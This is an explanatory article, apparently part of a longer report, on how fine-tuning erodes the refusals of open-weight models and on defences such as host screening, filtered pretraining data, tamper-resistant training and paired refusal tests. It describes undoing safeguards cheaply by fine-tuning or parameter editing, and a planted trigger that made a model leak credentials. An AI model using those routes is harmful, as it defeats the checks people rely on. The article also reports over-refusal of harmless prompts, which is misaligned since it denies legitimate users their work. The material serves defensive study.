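A host runs its checks whether or not the customer wants them, so it can act against both accidents and deliberate misuse. Screening the training data can stop crude misuse but does little about accidents, because data like the clinic's letters contains nothing to flag. Testing the finished model can catch both accidents and misuse. Verifying the customer's identity deters misuse by making it traceable, but has no effect on accidents.

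Working for the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues found that screening cannot stop every determined attacker (*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, 2025).

Stricter screening would also turn away many honest customers. Suppose that one job in 1,000 is malicious, and that a screen flags 80% of malicious jobs and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 jobs, it would flag 80 malicious ones and 1,998 harmless ones, so a host that rejected every flagged job would turn away about 25 harmless jobs for each malicious one. Clinics and security firms would suffer most, because their data mention drugs and attacks. The host can reduce these losses by asking the people behind flagged jobs who they are and what the model is for before it decides. Hobbyists with no institution may still struggle to answer questions that a hospital can answer easily.

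These checks matter most for the largest open-weight models, because someone a host rejects can still fine-tune a small model at home. A host that lets customers download their trained weights, as Tinker does, has to finish its checks before the download.

### What base-model developers can build in

Developers of base models can protect even people who take no precautions. They can, for example, filter dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data, so that a model can provide less of it if fine-tuning removes its refusals. This helps against both accidents and deliberate misuse.

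In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents about hazardous biology out of the training data. According to Casper and colleagues, the filter used less than 1% as much computing as training the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. The resulting models withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

The filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper along with the question. An open-weight model with a search tool might find such a document itself, and nobody can force its user to keep a safety filter on the search. One technique for making models "unlearn" dangerous material did stop them from using supplied documents in this way, but tampering could undo it. Human beginners search less well than experts, but it is unknown whether models that lack knowledge of biology would also search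 less well than knowledgeable ones. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large models.

The evidence so far suggests that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole field of science. It has given less lasting protection when the target was a very narrow topic or a general tendency, such as writing toxic text. Casper and colleagues also report that OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Hacking is hard to filter out because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. For sexual deepfakes, the modifier supplies the photographs of the victim, so a developer could filter out only sexual images, which a determined modifier could train back in.

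The other way is tamper-resistant training, which a developer applies after pretraining to make later harmful fine-tuning fail or take longer. Attackers can usually undo ordinary safety training and unlearning within dozens of fine-tuning steps. Papers that propose tamper-resistant methods often report that models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But when other teams attacked the protected models, the most resistant models lasted only several hundred steps.

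The gap is partly due to counting training steps in one case and examples in the other. A step usually processes a batch of examples, so 300 steps with 16 examples each come to 4,800 examples. The outside testers also varied their methods, and a model that resists one kind of attack can fail against another with different settings. Defenses that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

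Several hundred steps is a weak defence against an attacker, but it is longer than many honest jobs. The clinic's 400 letters, in batches of 16 and with three passes through the data, take

400 × 3 ÷ 16 = 75 steps.

Even today's methods for making models resist harmful fine-tuning could keep many beginners from weakening a model's refusals by accident, if those methods also protect refusals during harmless fine-tuning. This is still a guess, because tests have focused on attackers.

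Thousands of steps are also cheap for attackers. Running 5,000 steps, each with 16 examples of 500 tokens, would use 40 million tokens. At the $0.44 per million that Thinking Machines charges for an 8-billion-parameter model, the computing would cost $17.60. Casper and colleagues likewise estimate that such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suitable training data may be harder to get than computing, especially for dangerous biology, but they say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

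They conclude that with enough data and training, people can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make doing so laborious. That would still stop some beginners, at least until someone more skilled posted a model with the safeguards already removed.

Fine-tuning is also only one way to tamper with a model. People can merge models, remove parts of them, store them with fewer bits or edit their parameters directly, as Heretic does. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers have not studied how well tamper-resistant training holds up against most of these threats. A model that still refuses harmful requests after a thousand steps of harmful fine-tuning might stop refusing them after someone edits its parameters with a single command.

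Developers can at least measure the danger before they release the weights. When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test. They also suggest releasing a model in stages. A developer could first offer hosted fine-tuning with few restrictions on the data, watch what people try to make, and then decide whether to publish the weights. Some proposals would let people hold a model but use it only with the developer's cooperation. One relies on encryption, but current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, so an 8-billion-parameter model is at least 80 times too big.

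### A short test for modifiers

People who fine-tune a model can check whether they have weakened its protections by running the same test before and after. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced guidance that Microsoft and Nvidia published in October for organisations that run open-weight models. The two companies warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without affecting its performance on tasks, according to *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026).

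Microsoft and Nvidia advise organisations to establish where a model came from before they test how it behaves. A cryptographic signature lets them confirm that they received the file its publisher released. If there is no signature, they should record that as an open risk. The order matters because a test can miss a hidden trigger. The security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to plant one in a small open model. When the model ran inside a coding tool and encountered the trigger, it handed over the project's credentials. Checking for Alibaba's signature would have exposed the copy of Qwen that Mir2k altered, but it can't show that Alibaba's own file is safe.

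For the behaviour test, the most useful idea is to pair each harmful request with a similar one that the model should answer. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes the company's work on two of Nvidia's open models. One of its tests has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless look-alikes, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. Fine-tuning on safety data lowered the risk score of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals. Further training lowered it to 15.3 but raised refusals of the harmless prompts from 8.0% to 12.5%, an increase that a test with only dangerous prompts would have missed.

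Scale AI's results also show that modifiers should test a model with the settings they will use. The 25.8 score came from a version of the test in which Lightning reasoned in writing before it answered. With reasoning turned off, the same model scored 56.4 before the extra training and 38.1 after it. The model also pointed out that a fact was missing 86% of the time with reasoning and 37% without, a difference that would matter to a clinic whose doctors sometimes forget to write down a dose.

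The clinic could write 100 requests that its model should refuse and 100 similar requests that it should answer. Safety can fail on only some kinds of request, so some should look like visit notes, and the set should cover every language that patients use. Staff would give all 200 to both the base model and the fine-tuned one and read the 400 answers themselves. At 15 seconds per answer, reading them takes 100 minutes and avoids the errors of an AI judge.

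A test of this size can detect a collapse but not a slight decline. If the share of refusals falls from p₁ to p₂ on n prompts, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

If a model's score on 100 prompts falls from 95% to 85%, the standard error of the difference is 4.2 points, so the fall is probably real. If the score falls only to 92%, the standard error is 3.5 points, and chance could easily explain the difference. Seth and colleagues' medical model lost almost 30 points, which the clinic's test would reveal at once.

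People who modify models don't have to write every test from scratch. According to IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), a Chinese news report, Nvidia announced a set of tools called Model Risk Bench on 1 December for finding a model's weaknesses, training the model to correct them and testing it again. The tests are free but intended for companies. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) notes that some of the risks had no public test until Scale AI wrote one.

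If the result is bad, the clinic could retrain at a lower learning rate, add safety examples, try a patch or decide not to use the model. The computing for a professional repair can be cheap. Scale AI trained Nemotron 3.5 Bolt to decline requests to sort people by guessed traits such as religion, using 27 GPU-hours that cost about $186. The share of these requests it declined rose from 8% to 59%, and it still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions of the same tasks. But Scale AI sells this service and reported its own results, and the model still accepted about four in ten of the improper requests. The $186 also excludes the cost of the experts who wrote the tests and designed the training.

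### Cost, skill and what beginners skip

| Measure | What a beginner has to do | Effect on accidents | Effect on deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate or safer template | Nothing, if it is the default | Reduces them | None |
| Mixed-in safety examples | Nothing, if it is the default | Varies by model | None |
| WSR-Tune | Run research code, unless a tool builds it in | Reduces them | None |
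| Safety Direction Adapter | Find and load the right file | Partly repairs them, with more refusals of harmless requests | None |
| Checks by a host | Possibly prove who they are | Catches some by testing the finished model | Stops some |
| Filtered pretraining data | Nothing | Limits the harm | Makes it harder in some fields |
| Tamper-resistant training | Nothing | Unknown | Delays it briefly |
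| Test before and after | Spend about two hours | Detects large ones | None |

Money is a minor obstacle for most of these measures. Attention and skill matter more, so a modest measure that everyone uses can achieve more than an excellent one that few people know about. If a research method prevents 90% of accidental safety loss but only 5% of beginners use it, it prevents 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% of the total. If a default setting prevents only 30% of the loss but 90% of beginners leave it on, it prevents 27%.

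Testing a model before and after fine-tuning is the safety measure beginners are most likely to skip, because nothing seems wrong without it and the official guides rarely mention it. Coding agents could change this with little extra work. If the example file that Hugging Face's agent copies from included a short refusal test, people who start a fine-tuning job with a one-sentence request would get the test results along with their model. The agent could also add the results to the model's public page, where the next person to build on the model would see them.

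A standard test would still miss faults specific to one use, such as the unfair reasoning in Seth and colleagues' loan model. The agent could ask what the model is for and propose a few extra test prompts to match. For the clinic, these might be visit notes with a missing dose or a dangerous combination of drugs, and a doctor would have to decide what each letter should say.
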